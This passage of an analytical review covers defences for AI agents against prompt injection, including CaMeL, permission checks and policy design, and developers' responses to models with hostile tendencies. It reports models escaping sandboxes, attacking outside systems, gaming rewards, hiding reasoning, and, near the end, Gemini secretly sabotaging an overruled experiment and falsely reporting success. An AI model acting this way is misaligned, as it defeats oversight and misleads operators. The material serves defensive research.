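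Closing this gap requires checking what messages contain. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested a monitor that blocked any message containing the secret. It stopped every leak but also blocked four of the five legitimate tasks, because those tasks involved sending sensitive material to people entitled to see it. They recommend using content checks only for destinations that outsiders can read and relying on grants elsewhere. A team can sometimes avoid the problem by having the agent post somewhere private. When the researchers treated every permitted destination as internal, the leaks disappeared.

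### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

ScopeGate and DelegateGuard both act after the model has decided what to do. Another approach keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes the decision. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025. It builds on an idea that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL uses two language models. The privileged model sees the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out, but never sees the outside material. The quarantined model reads the outside material but has no tools, so it can only return information. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it.

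They give the example of a user who wants to tell Bob about a meeting. The privileged model writes a program with three steps:

1. Read the messages in the team's "general" channel.
2. Ask the quarantined model to find Bob's email address in them.
3. Send "Meeting at 3pm" to that address.

The program is complete before anything reads the channel. Suppose a message there tells the agent to forward the company's customer records. Even if the message fools the quarantined model, the attack fails, because that model can only return an email address and the program has no step that touches customer records.

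But suppose an attacker posts a false address for Bob. This changes a value the program uses but not the plan, so the program runs exactly as the privileged model wrote it, and a stranger learns about the meeting.

CaMeL handles this with a further set of rules, which it applies just before each tool runs. A rule might allow messages only to addresses from a trusted source. That would stop the third step if the address was false, but also if it really was Bob's, because the software tracks where an address came from but can't determine whether it is correct. The user would have to confirm the address, or the program would have to get it from the company directory.

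Nikolaou and colleagues add a check that examines the whole program before it starts. The check can reject the plan for messaging Bob before the agent reads anything, and report which step broke the rule so that the privileged model can write a better plan. This saves time on long tasks, where the agent might otherwise work for an hour before reaching the forbidden step.

CaMeL is one of several designs that use the same principle. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six patterns, which differ in how much influence planted text still has.

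| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results, though a malicious user can still choose a listed action |
| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before reading anything | Change what goes into those calls, such as the body of an email |
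| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Change the answer for its own document |
| Dual LLM | The planning model handles outside text only by a variable name, without seeing it | Change the value of the variable |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change the values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Affect the earlier steps, but not the wording of the reply directly |

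A team can choose a pattern based on what the agent needs to learn from the text. A program that looks for invoices in a folder only needs a yes or no for each file, so map-reduce is enough, and a malicious file can cause little harm beyond being wrongly counted as an invoice. An assistant that drafts replies to email needs much more from what it reads, and a planted instruction could affect the whole draft.

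The rule that David C recommends, under which a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, is simpler and stricter than any of these. It came out of a discussion on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista. If the model reads text from several people, the natural extension is to leave it only with the permissions that they all share with the user:

permissions after reading = P(user) ∩ P(author 1) ∩ … ∩ P(author n)

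An agent that read the "general" channel could then take only the actions that everyone who had posted there was allowed to take. CaMeL makes this restriction tolerable by splitting the work between two models. The quarantined model reads the text and has no privileges to lose, and the privileged model keeps its permissions because it never reads the text. The remaining weakness is the values that pass between them, as the false address for Bob shows.

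### Whether capability tokens would be enough

Hardy concluded that capability tokens solve the confused deputy problem, so a team might ask whether it could give its agent a carefully chosen set of tokens instead of tracking where things came from.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On Access Control, Capabilities, Their Equivalence, and Confused Deputy Attacks*, proved that tokens do not prevent every such attack. They worked with a small programming language in which each piece of code runs on behalf of some principal and each memory location has an owner. They call a program free of confused-deputy attacks if at least one of two things is true of every location the attacker would like to change:

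- the attacker can't affect what the program leaves there;
- the attacker could have written the same thing there without help.

A confused deputy attack requires an attacker who can influence the deputy but could not carry out the action alone.

Tokens protect Hardy's compiler because the customer, who chooses the target, has to supply the token for it. But tokens fail if the program already has its own token for the target and the attacker influences what it does there. In two examples from Rajani and colleagues, a trusted program uses the correct token for the correct location, but the attacker still affects what it writes. In one, the program copies a value from a location the attacker can write to into one the attacker can't. In the other, it writes either 41 or 42 to a protected location, depending on a yes-or-no setting that the attacker controls.

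AI agents are in this position most of the time. An agent that takes a payment amount from a fake invoice is like the program that copies the value, even if it is authorized to use the company's bank account. An agent that reads a CV and decides whether to invite the candidate is like the program that chooses between 41 and 42. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls the second problem "judgment manipulation" and notes that it can happen even when the agent doesn't mistake the text for a command. The agent has to read the CV to decide, and a dishonest CV can affect that decision.

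Rajani and colleagues also prove that tokens are sufficient provided the trusted program never holds a token for anything the attacker wants to change. They admit that this condition makes their language useless for almost all practical purposes. An agent with no access to anything an attacker would want is unlikely to be worth building.

Tracking the origin of data works better. The software labels each value with the least trusted source that contributed to it, then blocks writes of low-trust values to protected locations. This catches the copied value. To catch the choice between 41 and 42, the software also has to track decisions. If the program takes one path because of something the attacker supplied, everything it writes along that path gets the attacker's label. With both kinds of tracking, no confused-deputy attack is possible in their language, except through code the designer deliberately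 exempted.

The exemption is necessary because influence is often legitimate. Rajani and colleagues use a version of Hardy's story in which the compiler charges customers more for longer programs, so the program a customer submits affects the billing file. Full tracking would stop the compiler from ever writing a bill. The designer therefore has to "endorse" the billing code, that is, declare that it acts on the customer's data on purpose.

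Endorsement, like the last clause of the restated condition for a confused deputy, concerns whether someone entitled to make a choice had left it to the author of the text. A user who follows an online recipe has endorsed its oven temperature but not its choice of payment card. A program can enforce this distinction only if somebody has told it which choices are endorsed and which are not.

Software can track which values went into an ordinary program's result and which path the program took, but nobody can reliably do this inside a language model. The safe assumption is that everything in a conversation may have affected all of the model's later output. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) builds this assumption into a small programming language for agents, where a conversation takes on the labels of every message in it. Once a model has read one untrusted web page, all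 its output is labelled untrusted until the program clears the conversation. This is a good reason to use separate models for planning and reading.

### What this costs in completed tasks

Full tracking also stops some harmless programs, and tests with agents suggest that this happens often. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With its rules about values switched on, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 18 of 48 runs, about half as many as with the rules off. They got the same figure with both models they tried.

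*SPA* (2026) reports a similar loss for another system that plans first and then checks where values came from. The checks reduced task completion from 53.0% to 29.0%. About 53% of runs ended because a check failed, typically when the plan passed data from an untrusted source to a more sensitive tool. Like the agent that found Bob's address in a chat channel, the agent often had information that might have been good but no permission to use it.

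The checks reduced the number of successful attacks from four to zero out of 949. Planning first had already stopped nearly all attacks, so preventing the last four lowered the task completion rate by 24 percentage points. That loss might be acceptable for a bank, and all four attacks were on banking tasks, but it would be too large for an assistant that books meeting rooms.

The LLMbda researchers' analysis of 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack helps explain the pattern. In 97 of them, the attack needed an action that no reasonable plan for the task would include, such as a payment during a task that only summarises recent transactions. Fixing the plan in advance is usually enough to defeat these attacks. In the other 47, the attacker could succeed by changing values in steps already in the plan, and only those cases need the more demanding checks.

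They also built an agent that can endorse particular values. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its own rules turned off, and it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. Both failures came from the same task, in which the user tells the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Because the user had chosen to rely on the file, a rule about where data comes from could have stopped the attack only by also forbidding the same payment when the file was genuine. Garby and colleagues found that three other research teams had run into much the same kind of case.

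Endorsement has its own risk, because the planning model writes the endorsements and nothing prevents it from endorsing too much. But it writes them before it reads any untrusted text, so an attacker can't use that text to make it add one.

The protection can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, connected three agents, each with CaMeL's separation between planning and reading. A user asked them to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. An instruction planted in a database made the third agent also email the applicants' details to an outside address. The first two agents had treated the database's contents as untrusted and followed their original plans. But the third agent received the summary as part of its instructions and treated the whole message as if a user had written it. Anthropic had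 noticed the same weakness when one coding agent hands work to another.

The remedy is to send instructions and untrusted values separately, so that only the instructions reach the receiving agent's planner. On a benchmark that Peters-Gill and colleagues built, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% when each agent had its own protection, and never when instructions and values were sent separately. A team with limited time would therefore get most of the benefit by protecting each agent individually. Sending them separately also reduced task completion, though only modestly for the strongest models. This suggests that part of the loss comes from models that plan badly and may shrink as models improve.

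### Who writes the policy

Each of these systems depends on someone having written down what the agent may do, and it will enforce that policy even if the policy is bad. ScopeGate needs a list of approved accounts, DelegateGuard needs an initial grant, and CaMeL needs a specification of which sources to trust.

Tran-Truong and colleagues measured how much a mistake in the initial grant can matter. When the grant was well written, DelegateGuard blocked all 45 attacks in their main set and allowed all the legitimate tasks. When they added a single outside destination to the grant, as a developer might for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. Other mistakes failed safely but were just as disruptive. For instance, leaving out the permission to transmit data blocked every legitimate task.

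Policy rules can also conflict in ways that are hard to notice. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote a program that checks a policy before anyone uses it. In a customer-service policy with only eight permissions, they used it to find that no agent could ever delete a customer's record, because one rule required the agent to hold a permission that another rule said it couldn't hold at the same time. Gaps in the policy also let some attacks past their system, because nobody had marked a value as sensitive or a source as untrusted.

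Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of ScopeGate's policy come from a language model's output, even indirectly and even if the model wrote it long before the agent started work. The reasoning is that an attacker who can influence the model could otherwise influence the rules that are supposed to contain it. This requirement is demanding, since a team that uses a coding agent to draft its configuration files would be breaking it.

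A model can also fail to predict what a task will need. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao compared their hand-written policies with Progent, a system in which the model generates a policy for each task. With GPT-4o, the two allowed about the same proportion of attacks, but agents completed 78% of ordinary tasks under the hand-written policies and 68% under Progent. The generated policies often allowed only the values the model had predicted, and blocked legitimate calls that used other values.

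A reasonable compromise might be to let a model suggest a policy and have a person approve it, although this doesn't satisfy Mellafe Zuvic's rule. The person would need to check new outside destinations most carefully, since DelegateGuard's results suggest that mistakes about these are the most dangerous.

### When to ask a person

When a policy doesn't settle whether to allow an action, the obvious option is to ask the user. This works well for some actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that users who tell an assistant to send an email expect to review it first, which is easy on a computer. Reviewing it by voice on a watch would be much more tedious.

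They also warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. They argue this without measuring it, but it is consistent with Wu and colleagues' survey of coding-agent users, in which many developers said they often approved actions without looking closely. Even a careful person can miss an attack, because an email draft may carry concealed data and a harmful change to a program may look like an ordinary line of code.

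Asking people for approval doesn't recover all the lost work, either. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested a set of limits on delegated authority with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and simulated a person's approval for actions that needed it. The agent's task completion rate was still 8.6 percentage points lower than without the limits.

Software that tracks where values came from can ask the user fewer and better questions. It can ask only when an address, such as Bob's, comes from an untrusted source, instead of asking about every message the agent sends, and it can show the user which chat message supplied the address. "Send this to an address that someone posted in the general channel an hour ago?" is much easier to answer sensibly than "Allow the agent to send a message?"

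### Tasks that need broad authority

Some tasks are hard to fit into these designs. An agent booking a flight on an unfamiliar website seems to need to see the screen before it can decide what to click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a way around this: the planning model writes a complete plan in advance, with branches for the different things the screen might show. But that doesn't help if the steps are in the untrusted content, as when a user asks an agent to do the tasks listed in a shared document. The planning model would have to read the document to know what to do, which is what the separation is meant to prevent.

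Coding agents have a similar problem, because they need to read documentation and other people's code. In the safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider, a quarantined model converts all of this into strictly formatted descriptions, with limits such as 30 characters for function names. The coding agent would then lose the explanations and worked examples that make documentation useful.

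A planning model may defeat the protection by attempting a task whose steps are in untrusted text. One AgentDojo task tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In the LLMbda researchers' reruns, CaMeL's planning model wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file said. With the rules about values switched off, two attacks succeeded this way. The planning model had not read any untrusted text, but its plan gave the file's author control over the agent's tools.

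Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models, and they advise developers to build agents for particular applications instead. Dividing a broad job into narrower ones may help. For example, an agent that reads bug reports from strangers could write a fix without having permission to publish it, and someone else could review the fix and publish it. But the code might still contain what the attacker wanted, so this arrangement depends on the reviewer catching it, and the reviewer may have many other fixes to check.

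## Design decisions that follow from possible hostile intent

A team that doubts its agent's intentions will want most of the safeguards from the confused-deputy frame, including the payment check. It also has to find out how the agent behaves when nobody is attacking it, and decide whether anyone should be running it yet. A team using the confused-deputy frame has little reason to do either.

Companies that train models make most of these decisions. In 2026 they were responding mainly to reckless models, since Anthropic found no secret goals when it investigated its own incidents. Much of what they built would still help against a model with secret goals.

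### Testing what a model tends to do

An agent's abilities and its tendencies, meaning what it will do when it has the ability and the chance, need different tests. A model that doesn't break into a machine during a test may have declined to try, or it may have tried and failed.

Anthropic dealt with this in a simulation based on the Hugging Face break-in. The simulation made every step of the attack easy, so that skill would hardly matter, and gave the model a task it couldn't complete honestly. Anthropic tested eight production models, and none attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat on its tasks attacked it in 38% of runs. The variant's result makes the other eight more informative, because it shows that the scenario can lead a model to attack.

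A team that feared only planted text would test its agent with planted text and have no reason to test how it behaves when a legitimate task turns out to be impossible. Anthropic did test for misbehaviour without an attacker, but its audits before release did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 could behave. It had never run a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. The company now runs such exercises as standard and is adding tests that last thousands of turns or involve several agents. It expects other gaps to remain.

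A model's test results can depend heavily on the situation. Anthropic's researchers put newer models at the moments when the original models had started to do harm, and recorded what each did on its next turn. Opus 5 declined to continue every time when it took over from Mythos 5, but almost never when it took over from the unreleased research model. A team that ran only one of these tests on Opus 5 could have concluded that it was very safe or very dangerous. Mythos 5.1 was steadier, declining in roughly 75% to 85% of replays across three incidents.

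A product team can run tests like these too. Anthropic has published a version of its testing tool, Petri, in which one AI system sets up a scenario and tries to get another to behave badly, though the internal version can do more. The tests mainly require paying for model usage and having people read the results. A product team knows which jobs its agent does and where they tend to go wrong, so it may be able to write more relevant tests than the model's developer.

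### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably in a test, makes all these results harder to interpret. The usual worry is that a model behaves better when it thinks someone is watching, as Claude did in the blackmail simulations. In the capture-the-flag tests, suspecting a test seemed to make behaviour worse. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of the runs in which it did something severely harmful. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people it met were bots or actors. A team therefore can't assume that bad behaviour is either more or less common in real use than in tests.

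Greater realism would help but is hard to achieve. Anthropic's auditing system has to invent messages from people, and a model may notice that another model wrote them. Training probably adds to the problem because much of it uses simulated websites and applications. Anthropic suspects that its models may tend to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that evaluation awareness only partially undermines its alignment tests. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thinks it could undermine them quite a bit, and a lot more if the model is dangerous.

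An example with invented numbers shows why that condition matters. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a harmless model passes a test 95% of the time. If a dangerous model would pass only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that the model is dangerous to about 0.2%. But if a dangerous model usually recognises the test and passes 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 0.95%, so the team learns almost nothing from it.

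Tests built from real work may be harder to recognise as tests. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says that before OpenAI lets its staff use a new model for ordinary work, it replays records from its coding tool, Codex, to see how the model tends to behave. A product team that keeps its agent's logs could do something similar before switching to a new model.

### Changing how the model learns

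The confused-deputy frame might lead a developer to train a model to ignore planted instructions. It wouldn't lead them to train the model to give up gracefully, which is what Anthropic has been doing with "alignment environments". In one kind, researchers make an ordinary training task impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle. The model earns its reward only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle.

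Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 on a few early environments of this kind. It trained a second version without them and penalised that version for asking unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was no larger than those the company had previously seen between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the environments made the model lazy. Anthropic released the second version, and is now reasonably confident that leaving out the environments was a mistake.

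Its researchers later took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it on a broader set of alignment environments. On the company's 10-point scale for biased reasoning, the midway copy averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the copy with the extra training about 2.8.

This is fairly good evidence that the training works, because the released model and the retrained copy had the same starting point. But the researchers used only 12 scenarios, and a language model assigned the scores. The environments were also more varied than the ones Anthropic had dropped, so the experiment doesn't show how Mythos 5 would have turned out if trained in the original ones. A lower bias score also doesn't necessarily mean proportionately less harm, as the results for Opus 4.6 showed.

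The loss in usefulness is uncertain. Anthropic no longer thinks the environments did much to make the model lazy, and employees may have preferred the released version partly because it asked fewer needless questions.

### Looking for the cause

Anthropic also searched its training records for the source of the bias and found no single root cause. Its classifiers flagged milder forms in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes across five models. In the most common form, a model recognised that it was breaking a rule but reasoned that the tests wouldn't check for this. The rates didn't rise during training, which suggests that training wasn't generally rewarding it.

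One pattern looked more like what happened with the PyPI package. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and justified it by saying the website or application was fake. In one case, it decided to buy a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox. These episodes were concentrated in a group of computer tasks, some of which had flaws that made the intended solution unavailable. The pattern was more common in Mythos 5 than in most other recent models, but it became rarer during training, so it may have contributed to what happened with the package without being the explanation for it.

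Anthropic's broader hypothesis is that flawed tasks teach a model to cheat and that the habit spreads to other situations. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) describes a direct test in which researchers trained a model on 80 real training environments where models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several publicly available Claude models, did nothing as bad. Cheating in training can therefore produce dangerous behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show that it caused Mythos 5's behaviour.

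Keeping flawed tasks out of training takes a lot of time and effort. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training because the model had started writing notes to a "reviewer" nobody had mentioned and was gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty. In April, the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems. Some flawed environments still stayed in use longer than they should have because human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms.

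During the same period, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally trained some models on their chains of thought. It tries hard to avoid this, because a model that learns which reasoning earns a reward may learn to hide its real reasoning. This is a serious problem for a team that reads a model's reasoning to find out what the model intends, though it would be a minor one for a team worried about planted text.

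The newest models seem better, with Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaging about 1.7 and 1.6 on the bias scale. Anthropic wasn't closely tracking biased reasoning when it trained them, so it is unlikely to have trained them to do well on this measure. It can't say the same of future models, now that it tracks the problem. Mowshowitz makes the related point about the company's alignment tests that developers are likely to manage what they know they will measure.

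Only someone who can retrain a model can make these changes. A product team that rents a model from a developer can instead choose a different one or ask the developer how the current model behaves when a task is impossible.

### Writing down why the risk is acceptable

A team that relies on permission checks can show a reviewer its policy and test the software that enforces it. Once the team also has to rely on the model's good behaviour, no single test can establish whether that reliance is justified, so developers have started writing out the whole argument for it.

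*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a given context. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases for years. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new AI abilities make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

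In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's April 2026 update also rated the risk "very low", but the company raised its rating to "low" in August.

Mowshowitz goes through the August argument step by step. Anthropic divides misalignment into the kinds it already knows about, unknown kinds that would appear across a wide range of situations, and unknown kinds that would appear only in narrow conditions. For each of these, the risk is

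probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent,

and the total risk is the sum. Anthropic then makes these judgements:

| Kind of misalignment | How likely or harmful | Whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Low expected harm | Likely |
| Unknown and widespread | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and limited to narrow conditions | Low expected harm, with less confidence | Likely |

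These judgements led Anthropic to a risk rating of "very low", but it settled on "low" because it had become less certain of them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited the recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic had not discovered a model with a dangerous goal.

The formula can understate the risk because both of its estimates may be wrong for the same reason. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance of a dangerous tendency and that safeguards would miss 10% of the harm, which gives a product of 0.1%. Both figures depend on the model being bad at hiding things. If it is good at hiding them, the chance that testing missed a dangerous tendency might be 5%, and safeguards might miss 80% of the harm. The product would then be 4%, forty times as high. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other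 claims would fail if its models had strong covert abilities.

Mowshowitz accepts that the overall risk is low but disputes several steps in the argument. He doubts that safeguards would be somewhat likely to contain a widespread problem nobody knows about, because testing and monitoring would already have missed it. He points out that "narrow conditions" could include a model being confident that it isn't in a test. He also asks whether Anthropic would notice a problem, since it found its own models' break-ins only when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

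Anthropic has since answered part of that last question. It searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no further case as severe as the four it already knew about. This is reassuring about the past, but Claude did much of the checking, and Anthropic is unsure how far to trust Claude.

There is little evidence that risk reports prevent incidents, but they do disclose problems. Mowshowitz was sceptical of them at first but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed alarming things it could have kept quiet, including an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. The August report is 186 pages long, so this kind of openness takes a lot of work.

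A rating also has little effect unless somebody has decided what to do when it changes. Axios reports that Anthropic was not broadly slowing development, although its assessment had worsened. Mowshowitz regrets that developers no longer treat thresholds as firm commitments to act, and expects them to revise a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

Outside assessors can make the argument harder to distort. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that will examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The company's protocols cover secure on-site workspace, discussions with employees and dispute resolution.

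A product team couldn't write a case like Anthropic's because it has no training records and sees few of the developer's tests. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explicitly leaves out companies that build products on other developers' models. A product team can still write a shorter argument about its own deployment, covering what the agent can reach and what would stop it if it behaved badly.

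### Pausing and containing

Developers sometimes decide that they can't yet justify continuing development. OpenAI gave two reasons for concern in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026): the Hugging Face incident, and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability in the company's safety framework. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest model for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold.

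OpenAI paused again on September 20, after an agent in training gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the job. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated and added two independent layers of blocking.

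OpenAI's rules now differ by stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three, and the Japanese report gives the main protections for each:

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff, for ordinary work outside those environments | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
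| External deployment | The public and other organisations | Alignment, classifiers and investigation afterwards |

OpenAI applies its strictest containment during research, when the fewest outsiders can reach the model. Someone who worried only about planted text would probably do the reverse, tightening the controls once strangers' emails and web pages started to arrive. OpenAI worries about research because the model hasn't finished its safety training and takes huge numbers of actions that nobody reviews one by one. Researchers may also run it on a scale that no customer would, such as a group of 10,000 agents working on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, which is OpenAI's example.

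OpenAI therefore trains its frontier models without an internet connection and uses its strongest models to look for weaknesses in the barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (2026) reports that the models found some, including ways out of hardened virtual machines. This is good evidence that the testing works, but other weaknesses may remain.

The company can also stop a model faster. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also halts it if the system itself fails. This doesn't shorten the time people take to decide, which may have caused some of the delay in September. OpenAI has automated the decision in one important case. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the job stops without waiting for a person.

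Anthropic's pauses were narrower. After its July disclosure, the company suspended outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, briefly suspended its own, and stopped the riskier parts of reinforcement learning for several weeks. It also built monitors that block attempts to leave a test environment, end the task and alert a person. When tested on the recorded incidents, the monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but Anthropic had built them with those incidents in mind, so the result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar behaviour.

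Companies give up a lot to adopt these measures. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, an article from ai-today.org (2026), reports that OpenAI sees its pause as a competitive disadvantage, since a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals. Anthropic had already moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring and stopped developing most new features. But it overlooked evaluations in that effort, especially those run by outside partners.

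A developer can also keep a model to itself, as Anthropic plans to do with the internal system it calls Model 2. Mowshowitz sees several plausible reasons for this and says the model may simply be specialised for internal work. Withholding a model protects the public from misuse, but much of the risk from a model with hostile intent remains, because most of the pathways in Anthropic's threat model involve the company's own code, data and research. Model 2 also does noticeably better than Mythos 5 on a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers.

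### What a product team can do without retraining the model

Anthropic's rules for outside evaluators include several steps that any team running an agent could copy with little effort. Two of these steps concern the wording of the task.

The team should write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as descriptions, such as "You do not have internet access". If somebody has left a connection open, the description is false and may mislead the model, as it did in the incidents, while the instruction still sets a clear limit. The prompt should also list which systems and actions are in scope, though the team will still need a barrier outside the model.

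The team should check that the job is possible before starting the agent, because agents often try other methods when they can't finish a task in the intended way. Giving the agent an approved way to give up should also help, as it did with Anthropic's research model.

A live monitor also needs the scope of the exercise. Anthropic asks its partners to provide it, and to have the monitor alert a person and end the run when the agent goes outside that scope. A monitor can still miss a lot. Anthropic estimated that Claude Code's auto mode would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. That model's work looked unusually like an ordinary security exercise, which auto mode is instructed to allow.

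After auto mode blocked it, Opus 4.7 generally left the real target alone. Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. If an agent keeps trying after being blocked several times, a team should stop the run and have someone review it, even if the software has blocked every dangerous action so far.

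## Risks that each frame leaves out

The best defence of the confused-deputy frame against the charge that it neglects hostile agents is that a permission check can work regardless of the agent's intentions. If software refuses to pay unapproved accounts, it blocks the payment whether a stranger's email or the agent's own plan led to the request. This defence works for a large class of actions, but it depends on conditions that sometimes fail, and some kinds of harm never go through a permission check.

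### Why the cause often doesn't matter

Mellafe Zuvic applies this argument to both prompt injection and tampering with a model before a company starts using it. Tampering can leave a backdoor in the weights, so that a trigger phrase leads the model to request an action the attacker chose. Scanning can catch some malicious code in a model's files, but nobody has a reliable way to find a backdoor in the weights. A permission check doesn't need to find the backdoor, because the model still has to request a tool, and ScopeGate refuses an unapproved account whether the model was backdoored or hijacked by prompt injection.

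Mellafe Zuvic doesn't discuss models with goals of their own, but the reasoning extends to them. ScopeGate's decision has this form:

decision = f(tool, values, trusted context, policy)

ScopeGate must give the same answer to any two requests with the same tool, values, context and policy, because the cause of a request is not one of its inputs. It would refuse to pay an unapproved account whether the agent believed a fake invoice or wanted money to rent its own computer.

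A payment check works without anyone having to judge what the model is doing or what it believes, which is a considerable advantage. Anthropic's researchers had to replay the Mythos 5 incident many times to form a view of what the model was doing, and they still found it hard to say what it believed.

But giving the same answer to identical requests doesn't guarantee that the answer is a refusal. For the check to prevent harm, three conditions have to hold:

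- the harmful act lies outside the authority that somebody granted the agent;
- the policy is right, so that it forbids what it ought to forbid;
- the agent can't defeat the software that enforces the policy.

Harm within granted authority can look like harm from a bad policy, since the check allows the action in both cases. The difference is whether a better policy could have stopped the harm and still let the agent do its job.

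### Sabotage with valid permissions

Lynch and colleagues gave twelve models a simulated laboratory job that is a good example of harm within granted authority. A project lead had overruled the agent's objection to an experiment meant to remove certain internal representations from another model during training. The agent thought removing them would stop the other model from saying that it withdrew its consent. The project lead had also restricted where the agent could post messages.

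In the transcript that the researchers examine most closely, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that cancelling the job would alert the team, who would probably restart it. It secretly set up the training run so that it would not change the representations, then reported that the run had finished without errors. It admitted this only when the project lead asked pointed questions about whether the run had used the approved settings.

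Gemini had permission to work on the training pipeline because that was its job. The project lead also had permission, so the case does not meet the formal condition for a confused deputy. No outsider had planted any text, either.

Checking that the pipeline was using the approved data would have stopped this version of the sabotage, and the check would be worth adding. But in other runs, Gemini rewrote code or invented the measurements the team expected to see. A research agent has to be able to edit code and report results, and a list of permitted values can't separate a useful edit from a harmful one. Somebody who understands the experiment has to look at the work, or at least rerun part of it.

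Gemini intervened without permission in 19 of its 20 runs. It hid its intervention in 11 of them and told the team in the other eight. The other models almost never interfered covertly, but ten of the twelve models interfered openly in at least a quarter of their runs, including Claude Opus 4.6, which did so in 13 of 20. An agent that openly blocks an experiment has still overridden its operator, but the operator can respond.

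Twenty runs is a small sample. By the usual statistical method, 11 out of 20 is consistent with a true rate from about 34% to 74%, and a model with no covert runs could still have a true rate of up to about 16%. The researchers had also tuned the scenario to find failures, mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and a different scenario might have brought out covert behaviour in a model that looked honest here. But the tuning can't fully explain Gemini's result, because Opus 4.5, which the scenario was also tuned against, interfered openly in eight runs and never covertly.

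Gemini also said more often than any other model that it might be in a test. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in seven of the 12 runs where it said this and in four of the eight where it didn't. This difference is too small to show that suspicion caused the sabotage. Because a model can recognise a test without saying so, the eight runs may not be reliable evidence of how Gemini would behave in a real laboratory.

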